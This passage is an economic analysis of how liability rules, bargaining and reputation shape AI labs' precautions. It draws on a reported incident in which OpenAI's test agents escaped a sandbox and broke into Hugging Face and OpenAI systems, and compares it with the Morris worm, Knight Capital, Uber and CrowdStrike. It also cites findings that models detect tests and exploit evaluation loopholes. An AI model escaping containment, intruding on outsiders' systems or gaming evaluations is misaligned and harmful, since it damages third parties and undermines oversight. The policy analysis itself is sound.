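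*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk (2025)* applies the same remedy to a model of two developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. The expected harm from a shared catastrophe doesn't affect either developer's decision, because each suffers it whether it leads or follows. But a penalty that only the deployer of an unsafe system pays raises the threshold for deploying.

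Negligence law can produce the right level of precaution at less cost to the lab. If a court sets the required standard at 3.0, the lab will spend 3.0, because it then owes its victims nothing. But the court has to determine what precaution would have been adequate and what the lab did. Shavell points out that the rule gives no incentive for precautions a court cannot see, such as how often a driver checks the mirror. Similarly, a lab can document its sandbox thoroughly, but how attentively the night shift treats the sandbox's alerts is harder to prove.

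Bargaining could also close the gap. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the people affected by a nuisance would agree on the most valuable arrangement whichever side the law favoured. In the worked example, raising precaution from 0.69 to 3.0 would make the lab about 1.4 worse off, after counting its own lower risk of loss, and would save outsiders 8.1 in expected harm. If outsiders paid the lab 2.0 to do this, both sides would gain.

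Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". To bargain, people must discover whom to deal with, negotiate terms and check that the other side keeps to them. Hugging Face had no reason to think it needed to bargain with OpenAI over ExploitGym, and OpenAI did not know that its agents would pick Hugging Face. A lab can negotiate in advance with a cloud provider whose servers it plans to use, but not with victims whom neither side can identify until the accident happens.

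Coase also argued that it takes two parties to produce a harm. Hugging Face accounts had left credentials exposed, for example, so better security habits there would have made the attack harder. If the lab must always compensate victims in full, they have less reason to protect themselves. The law usually addresses this by reducing or refusing compensation to careless victims, which Shavell shows can give both sides the right incentives if courts set the standards correctly. The problem is probably modest here, because few companies would expect compensation to make up for a week of emergency work and worried customers.

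Coase still did not favour regulation by default. He thought economists tended to overrate it, though he accepted that it was more likely to help where a nuisance affects many people and bargaining is expensive.

### A careful lab can still run too many experiments

A lab chooses how many experiments to run as well as how carefully to run each one. Economists call the number of experiments its activity level. Shavell introduced the distinction between care and activity level using the example of motorists. A driver who obeys every rule still puts pedestrians at some risk. Negligence law doesn't make that driver pay for an accident that wasn't their fault, so they will go out "on a mere whim" despite the extra danger to pedestrians.

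In the worked example, even the best precaution leaves each experiment with an expected cost of 4.0, of which 3.0 is the precaution and 1.0 is the remaining harm. Ignoring any benefit to outsiders, an experiment is worth running for society only if the lab gains at least 4.0 from it. Strict liability makes the lab face the full 4.0, provided it can pay. Under negligence, a careful lab owes its victims nothing, so it faces only the 3.0 plus about 0.1 for its own expected losses. It will therefore run an experiment worth 3.5 to it, even though the experiment costs society 4.0.

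The gap is much wider for the careless lab that bears a tenth of the harm. Each experiment costs that lab about 1.7 and costs everyone together 10.7.

Small risks also add up. If a lab runs 100 independent experiments, each with a 0.5% chance of an accident, the chance of at least one accident is about 39%. At 5% each, it is over 99%.

ExploitGym raised the question of how much testing OpenAI should have done, as well as how carefully it should have done it. A court looking for negligence would examine the sandbox and the missing monitors. It would find it harder to say whether OpenAI should have run the 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, or let some agents work for so long. Shavell suggests that negligence law generally ignores activity levels because judges would struggle to work out the right amount of driving, or of research.

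As agents become cheaper to run, how much a lab uses them may matter more than how carefully it does so. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of running agents is falling much faster than the cost of checking them, because checking depends on human time and expertise. Each firm then profits from deploying agents that nobody has properly checked, while the risk falls on others. Their model is about agents at work across the economy, but a research lab faces a similar problem if it can start thousands of agents more easily than it can supervise them. Automated monitors, such as those OpenAI now uses, would ease this problem, but Catalini and colleagues are wary of them because an AI system checking another may share its blind spots.

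### Experiments can also help outsiders

Experiments can also have benefits that the lab cannot charge for, and these have the opposite effect. A test that reveals a model's hacking ability can give defenders warning before criminals get a similar model. OpenAI's warning to the supplier whose software its agents had exploited, for example, could also protect the supplier's other customers. Pigou discussed unpaid services alongside uncharged harms. He considered scientific research the most important example of such services, because its discoveries often prove useful in unexpected ways and to people who never paid for them.

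If a lab must pay for every harm but gets no credit for these benefits, it may run too few tests. Suppose that a careful test has a total cost of 4.0, as before, and is worth 3.5 to the lab and 1.0 to outsiders. The test is worth running because its benefits total 4.5. But under strict liability the lab would pay the full 4.0 and gain only 3.5, so it would cancel the test.

A negligence rule would let this test go ahead, because the careful lab would pay only 3.1. The 0.9 of expected harm that the lab does not pay for works as a rough subsidy. Negligence may therefore be the better rule if tests typically benefit outsiders by about that much, and strict liability if they benefit outsiders much less. The real benefit is hard to estimate because it depends on attacks that did not happen.

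This is a good argument against taxing or suing safety research out of existence, but it doesn't excuse careless research. Outsiders benefit from what a test reveals, and monitoring the test doesn't reduce that. They also benefit only if the lab fixes or reports what it finds. A lab that keeps its results to itself, or runs the test mainly to train a better product, deserves less credit. Pigou's remedy for unpaid services was a state payment, or bounty. Paying labs for findings they share, while still charging them for damage, would encourage useful tests without reducing what labs owe for break-ins.

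### What the economics of cybersecurity adds

Companies have long faced a similar decision about protecting their own data. *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known model of it. A firm starts with some probability of a successful attack and spends money to reduce that probability. As in the accident model, it should stop when the last dollar spent reduces its expected loss by one dollar.

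Gordon and Loeb's most famous result is that, for two broad families of curves relating spending to risk, a firm should never spend more than 1/*e*, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect with no extra security. The curve in the worked example belongs to one of these families. With no precaution, the lab would expect to lose 10% of 20, or 2.0, and it spends 0.69, which is 35% of that loss. Society would expect to lose 20, and its best spending is 3.0, or 15% of that loss. When the stakes are high enough, a fairly small outlay removes most of the risk, and removing the rest is expensive.

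The ceiling depends on the shape of the curve and on the assumption that new security has no fixed costs. With other plausible-looking curves, it is worth spending nearly as much as the expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb also found that a firm may do best to spend little on its most vulnerable information if protecting it is very expensive. By the same reasoning, if a model is so capable that no affordable sandbox would hold it, a lab that considers only its own costs may skimp on the sandbox and run the test anyway. The sensible alternative may be not to run the test, which is a decision about activity.

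The 2002 model includes only the firm's own loss. In 2015 Gordon and Loeb, with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou, extended it to losses that a breach causes other people, which raises the ceiling on worthwhile spending by up to 37% of the expected loss to others. In the worked example, the ceiling rises from about 0.74 to about 7.4, though the best amount is still 3.0. A lab that follows the original advice perfectly spends 0.69, far less than the best amount.

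During Trump's first term, the White House Council of Economic Advisers accepted the general point in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), which warned that externalities may lead companies to rationally underinvest in cybersecurity. How much they underinvest is harder to say. In *Cybersecurity Investment Guidance*, Farrow and Szanton (2016) used legal cases to gauge roughly how much harm falls on others and how much of it the courts make the firm pay for, in effect estimating *s*.

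Economists have begun to apply the model to AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) applies it to how much a company should spend on controlling what its agents do. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) derives one of the same curves from research on how AI models improve with more training data, though only for lower-impact errors such as bad advice. Gordon and Loeb likewise excluded catastrophic losses. They assumed a firm that cares only about average outcomes, and noted that a more cautious firm would spend more. This slightly strengthens the case that self-interest deters unsafe experiments, since a lab about to sell shares may be unusually anxious to avoid a disaster.

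### If the lab misjudges the risk

The biggest assumption in all these calculations is that the lab knows *p*(*x*). Gordon and Loeb admitted that there is no simple way to find the probabilities even for ordinary company data. A lab testing for dangerous abilities has a harder task because it must choose its safeguards before the test shows what the model can do.

A lab that bears all of the harm but underestimates the risk tenfold spends the same on precaution as a lab that estimates the risk correctly but bears only a tenth of the harm. If the lab in the worked example bears the full 200 but thinks the risk is a tenth of its true size, it spends 0.69 and believes it has reduced the risk to 0.5%, the level that is best for society. The true risk is 5%, and the expected cost to everyone is 10.7.

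The two problems also compound each other. A lab that bears a tenth of the harm and estimates the risk at a tenth of its true level spends nothing on precaution, so the true risk stays at 10%.

A lab that exaggerates the danger will also make mistakes, by overspending or cancelling useful tests. But there are reasons to expect underestimates. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers can miss dangerous abilities. OpenAI thought ExploitGym was sealed off from the internet, which would have made the starting risk look tiny and a monitor look like poor value. Gordon and Loeb also treated the firm as a single decision-maker, but OpenAI's leaders did not know everything their colleagues had noticed about the agents.

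Larger damages only partly correct for a lab that underestimates the risk of an accident. A court could in principle raise damages to offset the underestimate, but it rarely knows how large the underestimate was. And a lab that thinks an accident is impossible will spend nothing to prevent it, however large the damages.

A lab takes more precautions if it expects to bear more of the harm from an accident or comes to think an accident is more likely. The July break-in probably had both effects on OpenAI, so its new precautions could reflect either or both. The attack on OpenAI's own systems would have shown the company that its sandbox was weak even if Hugging Face had lost nothing and no customer had complained.

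## Who paid when earlier software failures and tests harmed others

Too many figures are still missing to say what share of the harm from the Hugging Face break-in OpenAI bore. Fuller records exist for four older accidents that courts, regulators or investigators examined: a computer worm that a student released in 1988, a trading program that ran out of control in 2012, a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, and a security update that crashed millions of computers in 2024. The worm and the test car are the closest to agent experiments, since both were trials that harmed people who had never agreed to take part. The trading program and the update were ordinary commercial software, but their costs are better documented.

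### The Morris worm, 1988

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without anyone's help. Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote one to show how poor computer network security was. He released it in November 1988 from a computer at MIT to disguise where it came from, according to Quimbee's summary of *United States v. Morris*.

Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without attracting attention, so he built in a limit on duplicate copies. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Morris* (1991) explains that the worm checked whether each computer already had a copy, and normally moved on if the response was "yes". But Morris expected some administrators to protect their machines by faking that response, so he programmed the worm to copy itself anyway one time in seven. He badly underestimated how often the worm would check the same machine, and copies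 piled up until computers slowed down or crashed. Morris and a friend at Harvard sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late.

Morris skipped a realistic trial of his worm on a closed group of machines, which could have shown how fast the copies built up. He also weakened the one safeguard he had, because at full strength it would have made the worm easier to block. OpenAI faced a similar conflict in ExploitGym, where some safeguards would have interfered with the test.

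The usual estimate is that the worm reached about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet at the time, but this was little more than an informed guess. The court estimated that dealing with it cost each site between $200 and more than $53,000. In 1989 the US General Accounting Office, the federal government's auditor, estimated the total at $100,000 to $10 million. The total is hard to calculate because much of it was the time people spent disconnecting, cleaning and restarting their machines.

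A jury convicted Morris in 1990 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. Spafford (1994), a computer scientist who studied the worm, reports a sentence of three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the cost of the probation. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to cause damage. The judges ruled that the government had to prove only that he meant to enter the computers without permission.

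Morris's fine went to the government, so the sites that had cleaned up after the worm paid for the work themselves. The fine was about a tenth of the total damage if that was only $100,000, and about a thousandth if it was $10 million. The criminal conviction was the more serious punishment, but it did not end his career. He later helped found a software company that Yahoo bought, and became a professor at MIT.

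The most lasting change was a new emergency response team at Carnegie Mellon University, which the Pentagon's research agency funded within weeks to coordinate the defence against future attacks. The worm therefore drew attention to weak security, as Morris had intended, but it harmed other people without their permission.

### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was one of the largest traders of US shares. Its order-routing program, SMARS, received large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the stock market until it had bought or sold the right number of shares.

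In the summer of 2012, Knight prepared SMARS for a new trading programme due to start on August 1. Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* recounts that a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers and that no second technician checked. The old code on that server had once counted completed trades and stopped sending child orders when the parent order was full. Knight had since moved that function elsewhere in the program and had never retested whether the old code would still stop sending orders.

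The US Securities and Exchange Commission found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* that SMARS kept trading for 45 minutes while handling 212 small customer orders, making more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with billions of dollars of stock positions it had never meant to take, and lost more than $460 million getting rid of them.

Before the market opened that morning, Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about an error in SMARS. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Then, while trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse.

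The missing check would have been very cheap compared with the loss. At $1,000 in staff time, an invented but generous figure, it would have been worth doing if it reduced the chance of this accident by just one in 460,000. Knight had a financial reason to do the check even without a court or regulator, because almost all of the money at stake was its own.

Knight probably lost more than everyone else put together. Its trades moved many share prices, so some traders got worse prices than they would have otherwise, while others got better ones. As a group, the people on the other side of Knight's bad trades gained what Knight lost. The net harm to society was therefore much smaller than $460 million, and Knight's internalised share, *s*, was about 1 or higher. On the simple accident model, a firm in that position should take at least as much care as is best for everyone.

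The loss almost destroyed the company. Within days, Knight had to accept $400 million from investors in exchange for most of the company, and a rival, Getco, took it over the following year. In October 2013 Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty and hire an independent consultant to review its controls (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost, so it can't have added much to the incentive to be careful.

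Knight's accident shows that an expensive mistake can happen even when the firm responsible bears the whole cost. Knight's managers did not know there was a risk to weigh against the expense of a second check, because nobody had noticed that one server still had the old code or that the old code no longer stopped. A larger potential loss would have changed nothing that morning. It might have given Knight more reason to set up routine checks earlier, but the prospect of ruin was already a strong reason, and Knight still did not require in writing that a second technician review such work.

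The case also complicates the argument for regulation. The law firm WilmerHale notes in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that the rule Knight broke had been in force since 2011. It required brokers with direct market access to maintain controls and supervision reasonably designed to manage the risks. Another law firm, Seward & Kissel, quotes the rule's aim of protecting the broker's financial condition, "that of other market participants" and the wider financial system. The rule was therefore meant to address externalities as well as a firm's own mistakes. But the SEC brought its first case under the rule only after Knight's accident, and its inspectors had not caught the weak controls beforehand.

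We can also learn little from one accident about how many others the fear of loss prevented. Trading firms send huge numbers of automated orders every day, and very few lose hundreds of millions of dollars in a morning. Self-interest may explain much of that record. The Knight accident only rules out the stronger claim that a firm will reliably avoid disaster when its survival is at stake.

### Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

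On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was testing its self-driving software on public streets in a modified Volvo, with an employee in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates accidents. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. By then it was too late to avoid hitting her. Uber had designed the software not to brake hard just to make a crash less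 severe, and relied on the employee to act instead.

The employee was watching a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and named her distraction as the probable cause.

But Uber had removed several protections that might have made up for a distracted driver:

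- **Automatic braking:** The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. Uber officials told investigators that the two systems were incompatible at the time, Streetsblog USA reports. The NTSB's objection was that Uber had not fully replaced what it turned off.
- **A second employee:** Less than five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of staff in each test car from two to one. Fortune (2019) notes that Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, used two.
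- **Supervision:** A camera in the car filmed the driver, so Uber could have checked whether its staff were watching the road. The NTSB found that Uber rarely looked at the recordings.

The unit that ran the tests also had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. The NTSB blamed an "inadequate safety culture" for the poor risk assessment and supervision. It also found that Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's failure to oversee the tests properly had contributed.

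Uber's choices were much like OpenAI's in July 2026. Both companies were testing a system they knew was unfinished, switched off protections that came with a commercial product, and made little or no use of the monitoring they had. The camera recordings are the clearest parallel, since checking them would not have interfered with the software test.

Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for a criminal case against the company. They charged the employee instead, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

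The crash also delayed Uber's self-driving tests for months. Uber stopped them everywhere immediately, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test in the state about a week later. Uber closed its Arizona operation in May and did not return to public roads until December, when it began a much smaller trial in Pittsburgh. In its prospectus for a 2019 share sale, Uber reported spending $457 million in 2018 on research into self-driving cars and similar technology. If the stoppage wasted even a tenth of that, Uber lost more than $45 million.

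US transport officials at the time valued preventing one death at about $10 million when they decided whether a safety measure was worth its cost. By that measure, Uber may have lost more than the harm it caused, which would make *s* greater than 1. But the figure is meant for planning roads. It doesn't mean that $10 million would make up for a death, and no payment to the family could compensate Herzberg herself.

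Investors had regained confidence by April 2019, thirteen months after the crash, when Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investment firm SoftBank put $1 billion into Uber's self-driving unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion. Uber gave up the business in December 2020, when it handed the unit to a competitor, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora. The crash may have contributed to that decision by putting Uber further behind, but the unit was also losing a great deal of money and the pandemic had hurt Uber's main business.

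Uber made extensive changes before it resumed testing. It put a second employee back in the cars, monitored drivers' attention in real time and kept Volvo's braking system available while its own software drove. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that its new software would have recognized Herzberg and begun to brake more than four seconds before the impact. The NTSB welcomed the changes but said some of them only began to address the problems.

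Arizona changed less. When the NTSB published its report twenty months after the crash, the state still had no safety-based process for approving tests. The NTSB urged Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing inattentive drivers, and to have experts review the plan before granting a permit. It also asked the federal road safety regulator to require companies to submit safety assessments, which were then voluntary. The investigators evidently did not expect one company's reaction to its own accident to protect people from other companies' tests.

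The NTSB's report was also limited as a deterrent because federal law prevents victims from using it as evidence in a suit for damages. The law is meant to keep accident investigations separate from disputes over blame, but as a result, the best available account of a company's mistakes may not help people seeking compensation for them.

### CrowdStrike's update, 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors a company's computers for signs of an attack. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that crashed more than eight million computers, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* (2025). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many of the machines by hand.

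In an analysis published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to an update that made Falcon try to read a 21st item of data when it had been given only 20. An automated checker should have caught the mismatch, but it was itself faulty. CrowdStrike also sent the update to all its customers at once. A staged rollout, starting with a small group of computers, would probably have revealed the problem before it reached most customers.

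Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that the update cost the Fortune 500 (the largest US companies by revenue) $5.4 billion in direct losses. That figure excludes Microsoft, whose Windows software ran on the affected computers, as well as smaller companies and most of the rest of the world. Parametrix expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion.

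Delta Air Lines was among the worst affected. It cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimates its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, Gizmodo reports. CrowdStrike and Microsoft dispute how much of this they caused. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that both companies blame the airline's slow recovery on its outdated computer systems and its refusal of help. Delta's chief executive said that CrowdStrike had offered only free consulting advice, while CrowdStrike said that its own chief executive had contacted him and received no answer, according to Fortune (2024). The US Department of Transportation investigated why Delta took longer to recover than other airlines and closed the case in June 2026, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*.

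Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court in October 2024. In May 2025 the judge let Delta try to prove that CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). She relied partly on Delta's argument that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. She also allowed a computer trespass claim but dismissed claims of fraud, product liability and deceptive business practices.

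Even if Delta wins, it may recover little. CrowdStrike's lawyers told Delta in August 2024 that the companies' contract limited any liability to less than $10 million, under 2% of Delta's net loss. The ruling suggests that the contract will cap the damages, according to Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike*. A lawyer quoted by Security Management, a trade magazine, said most cybersecurity contracts exclude or cap this kind of loss, so a customer can win in court and still spend more on the case than it recovers.

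Almost two years after the outage, CrowdStrike (2026) reported that Delta's lawsuit was still in discovery, the stage when the two sides must exchange evidence.

Airline passengers, who had no contract with CrowdStrike, have done worse. Some sued over the cost of replacement flights, hotels and lost wages, according to Midpage's summary. CrowdStrike argued that a federal law on airline deregulation overrides such state-law claims, and a Texas judge dismissed the case in June 2025. The Fifth Circuit (2026) upheld the dismissal in May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to rehear the case, according to *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit* (Chiem, 2026). Many passengers received refunds or other help from their airlines, which shifted the cost to the airlines rather than to CrowdStrike.

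CrowdStrike's annual accounts, reproduced in its *Commitments and Contingencies*, show roughly what the outage cost the company. After insurance, it spent $60.1 million on the outage and related matters in the year to January 2025, and $117.7 million the following year. It spent another $18.1 million in the three months to April 2026, for a total of about $196 million. Some of this went to lawyers and other advisers rather than to compensation.

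The settlements CrowdStrike offered to certain customers were too small to affect its accounts, and insurance covered all of them. It also gave customers "commitment packages", mainly extra products and flexible terms, to persuade them to stay. The $196 million does not include the revenue it gave up this way. Shareholders recovered nothing from their main lawsuit, which a court dismissed in January 2026.

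CrowdStrike's customers mostly stayed after the outage. A year later, the annual value of its subscriptions was $4.66 billion (CrowdStrike, 2025), growing by 20% a year compared with the 32% it had reported just after the outage. Growth rose to 27% in October 2026, bringing subscriptions to $6.26 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *CrowdStrike to acquire Zscaler for $43.9B in all-stock deal* (2026).

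The share price fell by more than a third in about two weeks, from around $343 just before the outage. CrowdStrike (2026) later announced that it would split each share into four, which makes the old price equivalent to about $86 today. On December 4, 2026, the shares were trading at around $272, according to CFi.CN's *CRWD云安全ARR破10亿 AI升级驱动增长新周期* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Shares held since just before the outage have therefore more than tripled in value. CrowdStrike might have grown faster without the outage, but demand for its products has been strong enough to outweigh whatever damage the outage did to its reputation.

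CrowdStrike now releases updates in stages, tests them more thoroughly and gives customers more control over when to install them. As with OpenAI and Uber, most of these changes came before any court ruled.

### What share of the loss each party bore

The table compares the responsible party's losses with the total harm. The percentages are rough and include fines and legal costs as losses to the party that paid them.

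| Case | Loss to the party responsible | Loss to others | Share borne by the party responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | $10,050 fine, plus a conviction, probation and community service | $100,000 to $10 million | 0.1% to 10%, counting only the fine |
| Knight Capital | More than $460 million in trading losses and a $12 million penalty | No total, and other traders gained overall | About 100% or more |
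| Uber | An undisclosed settlement and nine months without road tests | One death | Unknown, but possibly over 100% on official valuations |
| CrowdStrike | About $196 million after insurance, plus concessions to customers | $5.4 billion for large US companies alone | About 3.5%, before concessions |

CrowdStrike's true share could be higher or lower than 3.5%. The concessions to customers and a large award to Delta would raise it, while the losses of smaller companies, foreign companies and passengers would lower it. Some customers may also have recovered money from elsewhere. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer told a court that third parties had already compensated the airline in full. The insurer has an interest in saying so because it is trying to avoid paying.

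Knight bore almost all of the loss from its failure and CrowdStrike only a few percent, yet both failed to make a simple check before deploying new software. The four cases therefore don't show that firms take more care when they bear more of the loss, but they can't rule it out either, since they include only firms where something went wrong. Finding out whether firms with more to lose are generally safer would take records of firms that avoided accidents.

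The cases suggest that firms can fail to take a cheap precaution for different reasons. Knight had a strong financial reason to check its servers but did not know about the fault. Uber knew that its software was unfinished and that its drivers might lose concentration, but it still cut the second employee. A larger penalty could plausibly have changed Uber's decision, because someone there had weighed that precaution and decided against it. For a fault like Knight's, requiring an independent check would help more, provided that somebody made sure the check took place.

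CrowdStrike's victims were mostly customers with contracts, while most victims of an escaped agent would have no contract with the lab. That difference matters because CrowdStrike, a large, fast-growing technology company that recovered quickly, is the most tempting comparison for an AI lab. Outsiders have not agreed to any limit on damages, so in principle they could claim their whole loss, but they may have to fight harder to be paid anything. CrowdStrike made concessions to the customers it wanted to keep, while it fought the passengers' claims in court.

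Herzberg was a complete outsider, and her family received a settlement quickly. But the family had some advantages that an agent's victims might lack, since the harm was obvious, the car was still at the scene and everyone knew whose it was. The Morris worm spread its damage over thousands of computers, and many of their owners had only a small bill and little to gain from suing a student. An escaped agent could do either kind of harm, and a lab would probably find it much easier to avoid paying for many small losses than for one death.

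## Whether customers and investors punish a lab for harming outsiders

CrowdStrike kept most of its customers even though it had crashed their computers. An AI lab's customers have less reason to leave when its agents harm outsiders, unless they take the accident as a warning about their own safety. Economists use the term "reputational penalty" for what a firm loses through reduced trust, beyond any fines and damages. Their studies suggest that the size of this penalty depends heavily on whether the firm harmed its customers and investors or outsiders.

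### How reputation keeps a seller honest

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, argued that repeat business gives a firm a reason to keep a promise about quality that no court could enforce. Suppose buyers can't judge a product until they have paid for it. A seller can make a large profit once by passing off poor goods as good ones, but every buyer then hears about it and stays away, so the seller loses the smaller profit it could have made year after year by being honest.

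Let *H* be the yearly profit from honest selling, *C* the profit from a single year of cheating and *r* the interest rate. The seller stays honest if:

*H* / *r* > *C* / (1 + *r*)

The left side is today's value of earning *H* every year forever, and the right side is today's value of earning *C* once, a year from now. At an interest rate of 5%, honest trade is more profitable than cheating unless a year of cheating earns at least 21 times as much as a year of honest trade.

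If *H* is zero, the seller always cheats, and *H* could be zero because in the simplest models of competition the price only just covers the seller's costs. Klein and Leffler therefore concluded that buyers must pay more than cost to get reliable quality, since the extra profit gives the seller something to lose. A lab that is not yet profitable stands to lose the profit that investors expect later.

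An invented example shows how this protects buyers but not outsiders. A lab makes $100 million a year in profit from business customers, and the interest rate is 10%, so its future profits are worth $1 billion today. It can save $50 million once, either by removing safeguards from its product or by leaving its internal tests unsupervised. For simplicity, either choice is certain to cause an accident that everyone hears about, and the lab pays no damages.

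| The lab's choice | Profit afterwards ($ million) | Value today ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all safeguards | 100 every year | 1,000 |
| Remove safeguards from the product, which harms customers | 150 once, then nothing | 136 |
| Leave tests unsupervised, which harms outsiders | 150 once, then 100 every year | 1,045 |

The lab protects its customers, since harming them would cost it $864 million, but leaves the tests unsupervised because it earns $45 million by harming outsiders.

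The last row assumes that customers don't react to an accident. If they do, the lab will supervise its tests as long as it expects to lose more than 5% of its later profits by leaving them unsupervised. An accident may not happen or may never come to light, so the loss from one that does must be larger. If unsupervised tests have a 10% chance of causing an accident that the public hears about and connects to the lab, the lab will supervise them only if customers' reaction to such an accident would cost it more than half of its later profits.

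Klein and Leffler assumed that buyers know which firm they are dealing with and choose it freely. They also left out theft, because they assumed that the government already prevents firms from taking things without consent. A break-in by an agent is much closer to theft than to a broken promise about quality. Klein and Leffler therefore explained why sellers treat their customers well while assuming that the law protects everyone else.

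### What share prices reveal

Researchers usually measure reputational penalties with event studies. They record how far a company's share price moves when bad news breaks and subtract the movement they would have expected from the wider market. They then subtract the fines, damages and clean-up costs the company must pay. The remaining loss is an estimate of the damage to its reputation.

Pollution is a useful comparison for an escaped agent because most of its victims are not the polluter's customers. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Karpoff, Lott and Rankine, 1999) gives the example of an electroplating company that dumps toxic chemicals into a storm sewer. The dumping harms fishermen downstream, but they can't take their business elsewhere because they were never customers. The company's customers still get good plating, so they have no direct reason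 to leave.

Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies' punishment for these violations came mostly from legal penalties. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, the study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69% over two days when the press first reported an allegation, and by 1.58% when it reported formal charges.

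In the 148 cases with penalty data, fines, damages and clean-up costs averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, while the average fall in share value was 0.62%. The legal costs were more than enough to explain what shareholders lost. When the researchers left out cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss seemed to come from reputation, but that amount was not statistically different from zero.

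Share prices move for many reasons, so a small reputational penalty could easily go undetected in one sample. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer cases and again found no significant penalty on average. It also found that legal penalties had grown in dollars but shrunk relative to the value of the companies paying them.

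Fraud has very different results. Karpoff and Lott found in 1993 that reputational losses made up more than 90% of the cost to firms that had defrauded private parties. *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, a study of companies that published false accounts, puts the reputational loss at over 7.5 times the legal penalty. The firms in both studies had cheated people whose money or cooperation they would need again.

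Pollution and fraud differ in more ways than who they harm. Armour, Mayer and Polo made a closer comparison in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (2017) by looking only at firms that Britain's financial regulators had penalised. The regulators announce each case once, with full details of the penalty, which makes it easier to separate the fine from the loss of trust. Reputational losses were nearly nine times the size of the fines, but they occurred only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors.

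When the misconduct had harmed third parties, the announcement of a fine had "if anything, a weakly positive effect" on share prices, according to a 2011 version of the study. This may be because investors had feared a larger fine. The researchers argued in a VoxEU column that regulators should impose much larger penalties for harm to third parties, because the market does not add a penalty of its own.

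Cyberattacks fit the same pattern, though less clearly. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk management, firm reputation, and the impact of successful cyberattacks*, studied 307 attacks on 224 American firms between 2005 and 2017. They found that shareholders lost far more than the direct costs of an attack when hackers had taken people's financial information. In slides Kamiya and colleagues presented in 2020, covering 165 of the attacks, firms lost an average of 1.09% of their value over three days if the hackers took financial information, and 0.23% if they did not. Neither the second figure nor the gap between the two was statistically different from zero, so the comparison is only suggestive.

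According to the slides, shareholders lost $104 billion across 75 attacks, about a hundred times what the firms paid in repairs, legal costs and fines. But the researchers selected attacks that were followed by a fall in the share price, so the total includes losses from chance and unrelated news as well as from lost trust.

Share prices also fall further when a company hides an attack and somebody else exposes it. Between 2010 and 2015, American companies that promptly disclosed an attack lost about 0.7% of their value over the following month, compared with about 3.6% for companies that hid one. Investors may have been punishing the secrecy, or they may have been reacting to the severity of the attacks, since companies tended to hide the more serious ones. Either way, studies that rely on voluntary disclosures probably understate how much a bad attack costs.

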